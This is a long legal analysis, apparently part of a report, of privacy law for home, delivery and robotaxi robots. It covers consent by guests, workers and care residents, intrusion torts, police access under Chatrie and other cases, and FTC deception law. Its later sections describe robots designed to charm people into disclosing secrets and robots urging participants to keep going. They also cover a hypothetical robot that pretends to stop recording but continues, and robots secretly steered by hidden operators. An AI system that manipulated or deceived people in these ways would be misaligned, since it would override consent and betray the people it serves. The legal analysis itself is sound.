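| Films the child and sends the video to the maker | Maker, if COPPA applies | Maker, if COPPA applies |

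Hosts may not realise they are taking a risk. A litigator writing on Mondaq warns that a homeowner's insurance might pay if the robot injures a visitor, but probably not if the visitor sues the owner over the robot's data collection. The litigator also expects the two kinds of case to overlap. For example, lawyers suing over a child's injury could learn from the robot's logs that it had been filming the child's bedroom.

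### Delivery robots and robotaxis

On the street there is no host, and the company that runs the robot usually controls everything it records. Responsibility is therefore easier to assign, because the company cannot claim, as Samsung did, that it merely sold somebody a tool. But consent is much harder to get, because a delivery robot may pass thousands of people in a day, and most of them would find a request for permission more annoying than the camera.

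American law mostly avoids the problem of consent by protecting people less in public. Anyone may generally film a public street. Wiretap law protects a conversation only if the speakers have good reason to think it is private. Two people talking quietly on a bench might have good reason to think so until a robot stops beside them. COPPA is unlikely to cover a child who walks past a robot, because the child is not using an online service.

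California's consumer statute still applies to a large delivery company. The statute's regulations let a business that collects information offline give notice with a prominent sign directing people to a web page. A sticker on the robot might be enough, but the robot will film most people before they are close enough to read it.

BIPA makes no exception for public places. A delivery company in Chicago could film the sidewalk, but if it scanned faces to recognise people who had vandalised its robots, it would need a written release from every passer-by it scanned. No company could get all those releases, so the consent requirement effectively bans such scanning. California gives weaker protection. Its consumer statute exempts much of the information that people have made public, but biometric data does not count as public if a business collected it without the person's knowledge.

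The passenger who books a robotaxi accepts the company's terms, but friends who share the ride do not. Under Lasnik's reasoning, getting into a car that somebody else ordered should not bind them to those terms. If the company recorded sound throughout the journey, it would face the same all-party consent laws as the maker of the dinner robot. Passengers can at least see that the car has cameras, and they can take a different car.

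### People who cannot easily refuse

Leaving is much harder for someone who lives or works with the robot. *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how households might share one. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 36 people from 15 American households to a laboratory furnished as a living room. Eight of the households included children under 18. Each household marked on its own floor plan where it would let a robot go, met a wheeled robot called Temi, and designed privacy features for imaginary situations. In one, a woman dictates a reminder about a surprise party while a robot with its microphones on rolls down the hallway. The participants knew that a researcher in the room controlled Temi and could make it act out their suggestions.

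Participants did not trust robots or their makers to respect everyone's privacy in a shared home. They wanted a separate profile for each person, rooms that were off limits at certain times, and recordings that only the people in them could open. But to restrict a video this way, a robot has to identify the people in it, and in Illinois that may require a written release from each of them.

Li and colleagues also found that people would not necessarily use the features they had designed. Some thought the robot's help might be worth the loss of privacy, and household members could disagree about how to manage it. The participants were volunteers, and all but one of the households included an adult with at least a four-year degree. The children came with their parents, and nobody took part as a guest, a cleaner or a lodger. The study therefore shows how people who already share a home might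 negotiate over a robot, but not what happens to someone with no say in buying it.

In the interviews by Bell and colleagues, people imagining a robot for a child wanted it to ask permission each time it used the child's data. That would give parents far more control than COPPA does, but it would also produce a great many requests and would rely on the right adult answering them.

Domestic workers have less bargaining power. BIPA allows an employer to make a written release a condition of employment, so a nanny in Illinois may have to choose between a face scan and the job. The release at least makes that choice explicit. A cleaner who comes for two hours a week through an agency may be recorded without anyone asking her. In California she could complain about secretly recorded conversations, but silent video of her working would give her no claim under the statutes in the table.

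A landlord who puts a robot in the lobby could include consent to it in the lease. Tenants who object would have to sign anyway or find another apartment, and a tenant's signature would not cover visitors.

People with dementia may agree to a robot and forget a few hours later that it records. In *Regulating Care Robots*, Blake (2020) discusses robots that health care providers give to patients. One example is Zora, used in a French nursing home where some residents held its hand and told it secrets. Blake argues that providers need specific standards for informed consent, and would also involve ethics committees, makers and regulators. A relative or guardian can sign for a resident who lacks capacity, but the signature does not show whether the resident minds having the robot in the room at bath time.

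Illinois has a more careful procedure for cameras in nursing homes. Under its Authenticated Electronic Monitoring in Long-Term Care Facilities Act, anyone consenting for a resident must first ask the resident in front of a staff member and explain that the resident can refuse. Any roommate must also consent in writing. The statute concerns cameras in a fixed position and audio recorders that residents or their families install in one room, so it does not fit a robot that staff send down the corridor, though legislators could extend its approach to robots. BIPA would not fill this gap, because it excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting. A visitor might therefore have rights over a scan of her face that a resident would not have over a scan of hers.

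Federal health privacy law would often cover the mother's data in a nursing home. It generally does not govern a home robot used for medical purposes, though participants in the study by Bell and colleagues expected it to.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict that consent alone cannot settle. Clinicians may want detailed data to monitor residents, while residents may want strict limits on recording and sharing. Staff may value time-saving automation, while families care more about human contact. The Australia-based researchers recommend visible consent controls, summaries in place of raw recordings, and blurred or simplified pictures wherever a task does not need detail. Their chapter reviews technology and proposes designs, so it does not show whether residents with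 dementia would understand the controls.

### Signs, owners' duties and blurring

The easiest remedy is for hosts to tell guests about the robot, either with a sign by the front door or when inviting them. A warning would let guests watch what they say, and it would answer most claims under the all-party consent laws. It would not satisfy BIPA, which requires a signature, or COPPA, which requires a parent's verified consent. It also shifts the burden to guests, who must accept being recorded or stay away. A sign would mainly protect the company when the person being recorded is a live-in carer or a resident with dementia.

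Legislators could instead require owners to warn visitors, and to switch off recording or send the robot to another room if anyone objects. Only owners know who is coming and when. The duty would require what considerate hosts already do, and it would help cleaners, who might hesitate to ask about the robot. But owners can explain only what the company has told them, and NEO's maker has told them little. They also cannot stop the recording while the robot is on unless the company has provided a way to do so. The duty would be fair only if makers had to supply a guest mode, and even then some hosts would forget to use it.

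Blurring people in the video does not require anyone's agreement, so it works equally well for a passer-by, a toddler and a person who cannot understand a sign. It need not involve biometric identification, since software can find a face in a picture without working out whose it is. 1X offers blurring in its remote operators' view, which suggests that it is practical for at least some household work.

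A blurred guest still has a recognisable voice, and anyone who knows the host's friends may identify a person from a coat or a walking stick. The robot also needs a clear view of people to avoid bumping into them. Blurring therefore protects guests from the company and its contractors only if the robot blurs the video before it leaves the house and the company deals with the sound as well. None of the statutes that apply to the dinner specifically requires a maker to do this. The Samsung decision gives makers some reason to keep face templates on the robot, but no reason to blur ordinary video, which BIPA does not cover.

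## Permission to enter, permission to record, and police access

Someone who lets a cleaner into the bedroom has not agreed to let the cleaner film it. Kaminski asks whether the same is true of a robot. The closest cases concern people with hidden cameras and microphones, and courts have ruled both ways. Police may also want a recording once a company has it, and constitutional law determines whether they need a warrant.

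### Hidden cameras in homes and clinics

Intrusion upon seclusion is the privacy tort that best fits an unwanted recording. It makes people liable if they intentionally intrude on someone's solitude or private affairs, physically or otherwise, in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The victim does not have to prove that the intruder trespassed or published anything.

In Dietemann v. Time (1971), two people working for *Life* magazine visited a man who claimed to heal the sick with clay, minerals and herbs. One pretended to be a patient while the other secretly took photographs, and a hidden transmitter relayed the conversation to colleagues outside. The man had let them into his home office, so they were not technically trespassing, but a federal appeals court held that they had invaded his privacy. The judges reasoned that anyone who invites a visitor in takes the risk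 that the visitor will repeat what happens there, but not that the visitor will transmit it in pictures and sound.

Another federal appeals court reached the opposite result in Desnick v. ABC (1995). ABC had sent testers with hidden cameras to pose as patients at eye clinics it suspected of recommending unnecessary surgery. Richard Posner, the judge who thought computer searches could not invade privacy, wrote the opinion rejecting the clinics' privacy claim. The clinics were open to anyone who wanted an eye examination, and the testers had filmed doctors discussing professional matters with them. He distinguished Dietemann partly because that case involved a home.

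The California Supreme Court distinguished being overheard from being recorded in Shulman v. Group W (1998). Ruth Shulman was badly hurt in a car crash, and the nurse who treated her was wearing a microphone for a television programme. Although Shulman knew the nurse could hear her, the court held that a jury could find that recording her words had invaded her privacy.

Shulman's case is the most useful for robots because it suggests a line between sensing and recording. An owner has to accept that a vacuum's camera will see the chair it is about to hit, but that doesn't mean the owner has agreed to let the maker keep a picture of the chair and whoever is sitting in it. A robot at home is also closer to Dietemann than to Desnick, and Kaminski thinks the greater privacy of the home could decide these cases. The maker's best reply is that *Life*'s reporters hid their equipment, whereas a robot's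 owner knows it has cameras and has probably accepted terms that mention them. That reply is much weaker against a flatmate who hasn't seen the terms or any sign that the robot saves what it sees.

### A vacuum in the bathroom

Suppose an owner marks her bathroom as off limits on her robot vacuum's map. A software error shifts the map slightly, the door is ajar, and the vacuum drives in as she steps out of the shower. It takes a picture and sends it to the manufacturer.

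She has a strong argument that she never agreed to this, because she explicitly told the robot to stay out. Her general acceptance of the maker's terms would hardly show that she wanted the opposite. A reasonable person would also find the picture highly offensive.

The owner would struggle to prove intrusion because it has to be intentional, and nobody meant the vacuum to go in. Kaminski warns that a robot's emergent behaviour may make it hard to decide who is responsible. The owner could argue that the maker knew its maps sometimes drifted and chose to keep collecting pictures. Judge Lasnik left a similar argument about Alexa's accidental activations for trial, although under a different law. The owner would have a better claim against an employee who opened the picture, saw what it showed and passed it to a colleague. A remote operator who deliberately steered a humanoid past a closed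 door could not claim that the intrusion was unintentional.

If she had never marked the bathroom as off limits, the maker could argue that she assumed the risk by buying a machine she knew could go anywhere. Courts accept this reasoning for some information, as they did for the couple embracing at a fair. But an Alabama court refused to apply it when a newspaper photographed a woman in public as a funhouse ride lifted her skirt. Kaminski suggests that judges may therefore treat bodily or sexual information differently from other things a robot records at home. Under that approach, she could still sue over the picture, but probably not over a map showing where the bath is.

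Section 1708.8 of California's Civil Code, which legislators wrote with paparazzi in mind, seems to fit robots better. It covers attempts to use a device to capture images, sounds or other "physical impressions" of people's private activities. It applies if capturing the same thing without the device would have required trespassing, even if the person using the device never enters the property. Kaminski thinks a robot that goes beyond the part of the home it may enter, physically or through its sensors, might violate this law. However, the law requires an "attempt" to capture something, which describes an operator who uses a robot to spy better than a company whose robot had an inaccurate map.

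A robot company could also claim a First Amendment right to record. Several federal appeals courts have recognised such a right, often for people filming police officers with their phones. A company that collected number-plate data cited this right in challenging a Utah law that restricted automated plate readers, and Utah amended the law to exempt private businesses. If a state banned robots from recording in homes without everyone's consent, their makers might bring a similar challenge.

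The companies' claim to a First Amendment right to record is weakest for the bathroom picture, which has no news value. The judges in Dietemann rejected a First Amendment defence even from a magazine that was investigating a quack. Kaminski says it is unclear whether a machine that records everything is expressing anything, or who the speaker would be. But she notes that the Supreme Court has resisted ranking speech by its value, which could help the companies. The right to record is a more serious obstacle to new laws about what delivery robots film on the street, where people already have a right to take pictures.

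### Police use of a robot's sensors

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it becomes relevant when police control a robot or obtain what it recorded. Since Katz v. United States (1967), a search has included any government intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police generally need a warrant for a search.

In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from marijuana grow lamps. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the device revealed something about the interior that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going in. The heat revealed nothing intimate, but the Court said this did not matter, just as an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. A vacuum's map of the furniture should therefore receive the same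 protection from police as video of the bedroom.

But the Court limited its holding in Kyllo to technology that is not "in general public use". Millions of people own robot vacuums, so police might argue that using one to look around a home is no longer a search. Kaminski answers that people do not commonly look through each other's robots, even if they may commonly own them. She acknowledges that the Court's decisions about aircraft could support the police's argument. In the 1980s, the Court let police look into backyards from a plane and a helicopter without a warrant, partly because flying had become ordinary.

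In Florida v. Jardines (2013), which concerned permission more directly, police had taken a drug-sniffing dog onto a man's porch. The Court held that visitors have an implied licence to walk up to a front door and knock, but not to bring a trained dog to look for evidence. Kaminski applies the same reasoning to a robot let into a room to do a job. Its permission to be there may not cover recording, particularly if the owner had good reason to think it wasn't recording.

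The analogy to Jardines is limited because the visitors in that case were police officers, while the robot belongs to the homeowner. It would fit well if officers persuaded a company to switch on a robot's microphone or send the robot into another room, because the Fourth Amendment applies to private parties acting for the police. It fits less well if the company has already made a recording for its own reasons and the police ask for a copy.

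### Recordings that a company already holds

The Supreme Court applied the third-party doctrine to bank records in 1976 and dialled telephone numbers in 1979, so police needed no warrant for either. Kaminski wrote in 2015 that the doctrine would probably cover what a household robot sent to the cloud if the owner had not restricted the robot or had reason to know that it was recording. The Fourth Amendment protects the home most strongly, but a robot could remove that protection by uploading what it recorded there.

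Some courts had already begun to limit the doctrine. In United States v. Warshak (2010), a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect their emails to remain private from police even though their email provider can read them. The judges accepted that a customer agreement could be broad enough to defeat this expectation, but doubted that most were. The Supreme Court went further in Carpenter v. United States (2018), requiring a warrant for seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. These records were unusually revealing, and people who carried a phone could not avoid creating them.

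The Supreme Court, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), extended this reasoning to data that people had agreed to share. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to find the phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. The data came from Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the identities of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom the government charged with the robbery.

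The Court held, six to three, that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six majority justices, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Kagan replied that a single visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never allowed a grace period for surveillance. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court, which may still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

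The part of Chatrie that matters most for robots concerns consent. The government argued that users had accepted the risk of disclosure by choosing to turn on Location History. Kagan responded that Google had repeatedly asked people to turn it on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt did not mention how often Google would record their location, how precise the records would be, or that police might receive them. Kagan did not think that people who agreed in these circumstances had really shared their movements with Google. A majority of the Supreme Court has now applied reasoning close to Solove's criticism of privacy consent to the third-party doctrine.

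### Whether Chatrie protects robot owners

An owner has several good arguments that police need a warrant for video from a household robot. The video shows the inside of a home and can reveal much more than a location. In Chatrie, the Court compared Location History to the emails, photographs and calendars that people keep on a company's servers but still regard as their own. An owner who opens an app to see the robot's map or check on the dog could say the same about those recordings. Robot companies also often explain what they collect no better than Google did. Customers who pre-ordered NEO accepted a privacy policy that did not mention the robot's cameras.

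Prosecutors would reply that the decision is about phones. Kagan relied on the fact that more than nine in ten Americans own a smartphone and can hardly take part in modern life without one, whereas nobody needs a $20,000 humanoid to do so. They could add that bringing home a machine with cameras is a more deliberate choice than tapping a prompt while setting up a phone.

Kagan rejected a similar argument about Location History, which most Google users had apparently never turned on. She thought it unworkable to decide protection feature by feature, or to make it depend on how many people used a service. The same objections apply to deciding protection device by device. But she reasoned that people carry phones in order to use what is on them, and this does not extend easily to a separate machine. A robot's owner who views its recordings on a phone might be able to rely on her reasoning,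 but it would be odd for a constitutional right to depend on whether the owner used the app.

The owner's argument is weaker for recordings that only the company uses. Tau's training footage, for example, looks more like a bank's own records than like a diary. Under Warshak, Tau's openness about who may watch the footage could weaken its customers' privacy claims. A company that told customers less might leave them with a stronger expectation of privacy, which is perverse in a legal system that relies on notice. Chatrie makes this less likely because the Court looked beyond what users had formally accepted, but the Court did not consider a company that had explained everything clearly.

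Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but would have based it on property. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "effects", and he considered the location data to be Chatrie's because he could edit, export or delete it and Google's terms called it "your" information. In his view, letting Google store and use the data did not change this, just as people still own a car after giving the keys to a valet. A robot's owner who can download and delete its recordings would have a strong claim under this approach. Tau's customers can also ask for deletion, but the permanent licence they give Tau makes their claim less certain.

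Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the majority had left police with no way to tell which records need a warrant. He asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and the same question applies to robot video. State courts had already disagreed about such data. The litigator William Fallon points to a 2025 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

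Guests have less protection than owners. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and the Supreme Court has held that a short-term visitor on business in someone else's home generally cannot object to a search of it. A dinner guest might therefore be unable to challenge police access to the host's robot, even if the host could. Police also don't need a warrant if the host agrees to give them the recording.

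Police need no warrant to hear from a friend who decides to inform on a suspect, and Kaminski thinks courts might treat a robot that someone confides in as such a "false friend." They could instead compare the robot to a diary, which receives much more protection. Chatrie gives some support to the diary comparison, since Kagan described Location History as a "personal journal" that users consult for their own purposes. People may reveal more to a companion robot than they would write down, but the comparison is harder to defend if the robot's maker keeps the conversations where the owner cannot see them.

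### The Stored Communications Act

Congress could protect robot recordings even where the Constitution does not. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 set rules for police who want emails and other communications from the companies that hold them. The Act also generally bars those companies from voluntarily giving the contents to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies and the customer's consent.

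Kaminski doubts that the Act covers most of what a household robot stores, because the Act protects communications. A vacuum that measures the distance to a wall is not communicating with anybody in the ordinary sense. However, the Act defines electronic communications broadly enough to include a transfer of images or data, so the robot's upload to the cloud might qualify.

The larger obstacle is that the Act covers only services that let people communicate with others and services that store or process data for the public. A robot maker usually provides neither, because it receives the data itself and uses it to run its product. In 2005, a federal judge held that JetBlue did not become a communications provider by taking bookings over the internet, and a robot maker could make the same argument.

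A maker that lets owners save videos in the cloud looks more like a storage company, but the Act protects stored data only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to look at it in order to provide other services. A company that trains its models on the videos may fall outside this provision. An owner who agrees to training could therefore unknowingly lose a statutory protection against police access.

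The gap matters most when a company wants to cooperate with police. Chatrie limits what police can demand, but the Fourth Amendment does not stop a company from giving them a recording voluntarily. If the Stored Communications Act doesn't apply either, the owner has to rely on the company's promises and whatever protection state law provides.

### What police have asked robot companies for

Robotaxis provide the best evidence of how police access works in practice. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes how police in San Mateo, California, stopped a Waymo carrying two 15-year-olds in July 2026. The teenagers had allegedly been drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and called the police. Officers released the teenagers to their parents but said that charges might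 depend on the video from inside the car.

The call required no warrant because Waymo acted on its own. Many people would want a company to report what looks like a real gun. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. Shulman's case suggests a limit to this comparison, because a driver's glance does not create a video that police can study afterwards. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who has ridden in Waymos, said being alone in a car makes people think they are in private.

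Waymo has been less cooperative in other cases. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes police records from the Phoenix area, where 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. In several of these, officers asked for video, never received it, and closed or suspended the case. After one crash in 2023, a passenger had even photographed the other car's license plate. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order and challenges requests that are too broad.

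These refusals are striking because Waymo was the victim. A local defence lawyer suspected that the company wanted to avoid liability, and an engineering professor thought the footage might reveal cars braking for no reason, but neither offered evidence. Officers could have sought a warrant. These cases show that a company's policy can protect the people its robots film, but the company can drop that policy whenever it likes. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026) reports that police also got nothing from a Waymo in which a thief had escaped.

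Police have obtained robotaxi video in other investigations. Neuman mentions that footage from a passing Waymo helped detectives investigate a 2025 hit-and-run in Los Angeles. Accounts conflict on whether police have used such footage against protesters. Gizmodo reports that police had used Waymo footage in protest investigations, always with a warrant or subpoena. Neuman found no evidence that they used it at the 2025 immigration protests in Los Angeles, where demonstrators vandalised the cars.

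There are fewer documented cases involving other robots. 404 Media reported in 2023 that the delivery company Serve Robotics had given Los Angeles police video of an attempt to steal one of its robots. Police have also obtained video from stationary home devices. Amazon told Senator Edward Markey in July 2022 that its Ring doorbell business had given police footage 11 times that year without the owner's consent, in what it judged to be emergencies. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Those figures cover all of its platforms, including Waymo, so they are almost no help in estimating how often police ask for robotaxi video.

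The law on video from the street is likely to remain more favourable to police than the law on video from homes. The Supreme Court has long held that drivers on public roads have little privacy in their movements, and in Carpenter it said it was not questioning ordinary security cameras. A clip from one Waymo that passed a crash looks much like security footage. It would be different if police asked the company to search months of recordings from its whole fleet for one person's face, because they could then reconstruct that person's movements after the fact, which is what troubled the Court about phone records. The state drone laws that Calo criticised would not prevent such a search.

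A company can also reduce what police can get by not holding the recordings. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. If a robot vacuum's maker stored recordings only on the device, police would generally need a warrant to enter the home and search the vacuum.

### Different rules for police and companies

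According to Kaminski, sharing data with a company weakens protection against the police but gives the company duties. This contrast is sharpest when the owner has accepted written terms. Broad terms may help the police, as the judges in Warshak suggested, but they do not always help the company. The legal scholar Christine Jolls has found that courts in some privacy disputes look beyond a written agreement and ask what people ought to be able to expect.

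A robot's owner could therefore have had a good complaint if the maker sold a video to an advertiser, but none if it gave the same video to a detective. The two bodies of law have different purposes, and a society might reasonably give police more access than advertisers to solve crimes. That would justify letting police obtain the video with a warrant, but it does not explain why they should no longer need one once the video is sent to the maker's server. Chatrie has narrowed this difference for phones, and its reasoning gives courts good grounds to narrow it for robots too.

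The law is sometimes stricter with companies than with police. The Supreme Court generally lets police lie about who they are to get into a house, while the FTC can act against a company that deceives customers. But an owner who wins protection from a police demand for video may still have no way to stop the robot's maker from using it.

### What happens when robots become ordinary

Both the tort of intrusion and the Fourth Amendment depend partly on what people reasonably expect. In a 2024 article, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the computer scientist Johanna Gunawan argue that privacy law can therefore weaken as people get used to small losses of privacy, which they call "privacy nicks". Each nick seems too minor for the law to prohibit, and once people accept it, a slightly larger one seems reasonable too. A family might accept a vacuum that maps the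 floor, then one that films it, and later a humanoid with an operator watching. By the time someone sued, a judge might conclude that everybody expects robots to record.

In Kyllo, and again in Carpenter and Chatrie, the Supreme Court said it aimed to preserve the degree of privacy that people had against the government when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Kaminski argues that if the Court holds to that aim, information that a robot takes from a home after going where it should not have gone should stay protected, no matter how common robots become. A homeowner in 1791 could keep officials out by shutting the door, and a modern owner's habits would not change that baseline.

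But the Court has not applied the principle consistently. Under Kyllo's exception for technology in general public use, people may lose protection as a device becomes popular. In Carpenter and Chatrie, the popularity of phones favored protection because it showed that people could not realistically do without them. Nobody knows which approach a court would take to household robots. Police could argue that robots are in general public use long before a judge would consider them indispensable.

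Gorsuch raises a more basic question, whether "reasonable" expectations are the ones people actually have or the ones they should have. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan's worry is most serious on the first reading, because experience with robots will change what people expect. On the second, judges can resist that change but have little guidance on where to stop.

Preserving older levels of privacy under the Fourth Amendment also does not restrain companies, because the amendment does not apply to them. A jury in an intrusion case still has to decide whether a recording was highly offensive, and jurors who have lived with camera-equipped robots for years may be harder to offend. The picture of the woman in the bathroom would probably still shock them, but video of her eating breakfast might not.

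## Robots that invite trust, and the law against deception

People can know that a robot is recording them and still tell it things they would not tell a stranger holding a microphone. The robot's maker can encourage this with a round face, a small body or a friendly voice. Even if the privacy notice is accurate, people's consent may mean little because the design led them to be less cautious. Federal law bans companies from deceiving consumers, but it is less clear how that ban applies when a robot misleads people through its appearance and behavior.

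### Experiments on confiding in robots and obeying them

MIT researchers built Boxie, a small robot, to coax stories out of people and film them. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) presents it as proof that people will give a robot "unquestioned access" because it is adorable and unthreatening. But Boxie's script, which he reproduces in a footnote, gave people better notice than most companies do. Boxie said that it came from MIT's Media Lab and was making a film about MIT that would appear on the lab's website. People could press a green button to take part or a red one to make it go away.

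People may have opened up because Boxie was cute, or because they didn't mind appearing in a film about MIT. Comparing Boxie with a plain box that played the same message would help separate these explanations, but Hartzog reports no such comparison. The creator of Boxie's successor, BlabDroid, told NPR that he deliberately chose a cardboard body because people feel able to open up to something small and vulnerable.

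Hartzog also cites research, the most recent from 2015, in which children treated robots as friends and told them secrets they would not tell parents or teachers. He doesn't report how many children took part or how many told a secret. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim but cites only Hartzog, so it adds no independent evidence. Hartzog acknowledges that children also tell secrets to stuffed animals. But a company can program a robot to draw secrets out, and an adult may be listening through it.

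According to Berzuk and colleagues, another social robot persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first revealing "secrets" of its own. But the study they cite, Youngme Moon's from 2000, used computers, as its title shows. If the technique works on a computer, it does not depend on a robot's body, and a smart speaker could use it too.

Other experiments found that humanlike design makes people more guarded. *People Can Be So Fake* (Calo, 2009) describes research in which people disclosed less, presented themselves more favourably and skipped sensitive questions when a virtual person was added to a computer questionnaire. Visible cameras also inhibited people, even when the researchers said the cameras were off. These results need not contradict the stories about Boxie, because a face that seems to be judging people may make them cautious, while a clumsy cardboard robot may relax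 them. A company that wants people to confide in its robot can therefore choose the second kind of design, but a humanlike robot won't necessarily extract more information than a plain machine.

Berzuk and colleagues describe a newer experiment, from 2016, that tested whether people do what robots tell them. Researchers gave participants menial tasks and told them beforehand that they could stop at any time. Whenever someone tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue. Almost half obeyed, although many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. Some said they kept going because they believed a robot could not respond to anything unexpected, so they gave in to it as they might to a person even while making allowances for it as a machine.

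In a 2019 field study, passers-by helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when its script matched their cultural background. In other experiments, people poured orange juice on a plant when a robot told them to, or followed a robot the wrong way during a 2016 evacuation exercise. Berzuk and colleagues warn that researchers often stage such studies to exaggerate the effect, and give the evacuation exercise as an example. None of these experiments tested whether people would let a robot record them. They also predate home robots that can hold a fluent conversation, and those robots might be more persuasive.

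### Whether knowing about the effect helps

Berzuk and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at the University of Manitoba, argue that people may keep responding socially to a robot even when they know it is a machine. People react socially to movement, gaze and faces from infancy, and film viewers can become attached to a character they know doesn't exist. Explaining a robot to people beforehand might therefore correct their beliefs about it without making their decisions any freer.

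They distinguish two conditions for consent, congruence and autonomy. Congruence requires that the robot's appearance match its abilities and that the user understand what it can do. Autonomy requires that the user can decide independently. A notice can improve congruence, but it does little for autonomy if the robot then pressures or charms the user into agreeing.

To show how law might respond, Berzuk and colleagues compare a robot's maker to a bar. A bar profits from selling alcohol, which lowers customers' inhibitions, so courts require it to help keep customers safe rather than leave them to bear all the risk. Berzuk and colleagues think a company that profits from lowering people's guard should likewise owe them more than a warning. They write mainly from a Canadian legal perspective and don't claim that any court has applied this duty to a robot.

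Calo had made a similar argument sixteen years earlier. His main example was Ms. Dewey, an on-screen librarian who hosted a Microsoft search engine and tapped impatiently if users waited too long to search. He reported that people feel observed by such characters even when experimenters carefully explain that no person will see the results. He concluded that notice and choice cannot help people avoid this effect because they do not perceive it.

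The research better supports the claim that social reactions persist than the claim that they invalidate consent. People can like a salesperson and still decline the extended warranty. Slightly more than half the participants in the 2016 experiment stopped, and people obey human experimenters too. Berzuk and colleagues would answer that a human salesperson can become tired, forgetful or sympathetic, while a robot could read a customer's face and adjust its sales pitch indefinitely. That is a good reason to worry about future robots, but the experiments they cite do not test a robot with these abilities.

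They also accept that every social robot gives a somewhat false impression, and recommend limiting it to matters that have little bearing on consent. By that standard, a robot may appear pleased when its owner comes home but should not appear to have stopped listening when it hasn't.

### Hartzog's case for existing law

Hartzog thinks that existing law can deal with most of these problems. He relies on Section 5, which makes two kinds of business practice unlawful:

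- A practice is deceptive if it includes a representation, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.
- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

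Neither test mentions a particular technology. Congress left unfairness broad because it expected businesses to keep inventing new unfair practices, and the FTC moved from print advertising to radio and then television without a new statute each time. Hartzog expects the same to happen with robots, based on complaints the FTC had already brought over software that spied on people or gave them false choices. The last column of the table describes how a robot maker might do something similar.

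| FTC complaint | What the company allegedly did | Robot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSpy (2008) | Sold spyware and showed customers how to install it secretly on other people's computers | Selling a robot with a mode for secretly recording guests |
| DesignerWare (2013) | Licensed software that collected computer users' details through a fake registration page | Having a robot ask friendly questions to build an advertising profile |
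| Sony BMG (2007) | Installed copy-protection software that customers could not find or remove with reasonable effort | Fitting a microphone that the owner cannot find or turn off |
| Frostwire (2011) | Shared users' existing files unless they unticked them one at a time | Uploading video of every room unless the owner opts out room by room |
| A flashlight app (2013) | Offered a choice not to share data, then shared it anyway | Accepting an owner's command to stop recording, then continuing |

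The CyberSpy complaint could help bystanders. The people whose computers CyberSpy's customers infected had bought nothing from the company and accepted no terms, but the FTC still counted the harm to them. A dinner guest secretly filmed by a robot is in much the same position. Section 5 does not cover a homeowner who spies on visitors for private reasons, so the FTC may be able to protect those visitors only by acting against the company that supplied the robot.

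The FTC can accuse a company of causing harm by giving others the tools to do it, which Hartzog calls supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of a wrong. In the DesignerWare case, the FTC alleged that the company itself caused injury by giving other businesses the software they used to spy. It made a similar claim against Neovi, whose website let people create cheques but didn't verify that they owned the accounts. Under this theory, a robot maker could be liable for designing a feature that makes secret surveillance easy. But the FTC has used the theory only occasionally, and Hartzog expects the agency to use it against robot makers only in extreme cases.

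Hartzog concludes that the FTC should lead the regulation of consumer robots because it has an established body of law, defers to industry standards and is used to working with other agencies. He thinks the FTC should apply its usual rules to familiar problems. For new problems, he recommends a light touch, deciding case by case and preferring disclosure requirements to bans. He would welcome the federal robotics commission that Calo proposes as a source of advice to the FTC and other regulators.

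### A robot with a hidden operator

In what researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, a person secretly controls a robot that seems to act by itself. A company could sell such a robot for the home and have its staff steer it and watch through its cameras.

If a company falsely advertises a robot as autonomous, the deception claim is simple. A misleading video could also be enough. The FTC brought a case against Volvo over an advertisement in which a monster truck crushed every car except a Volvo, whose frame had extra reinforcement. Hartzog compares such advertisements to a crowdfunding video for a home robot that showed speech recognition the company had not yet built. The company's chief executive admitted that the video was "not an actual demonstration".

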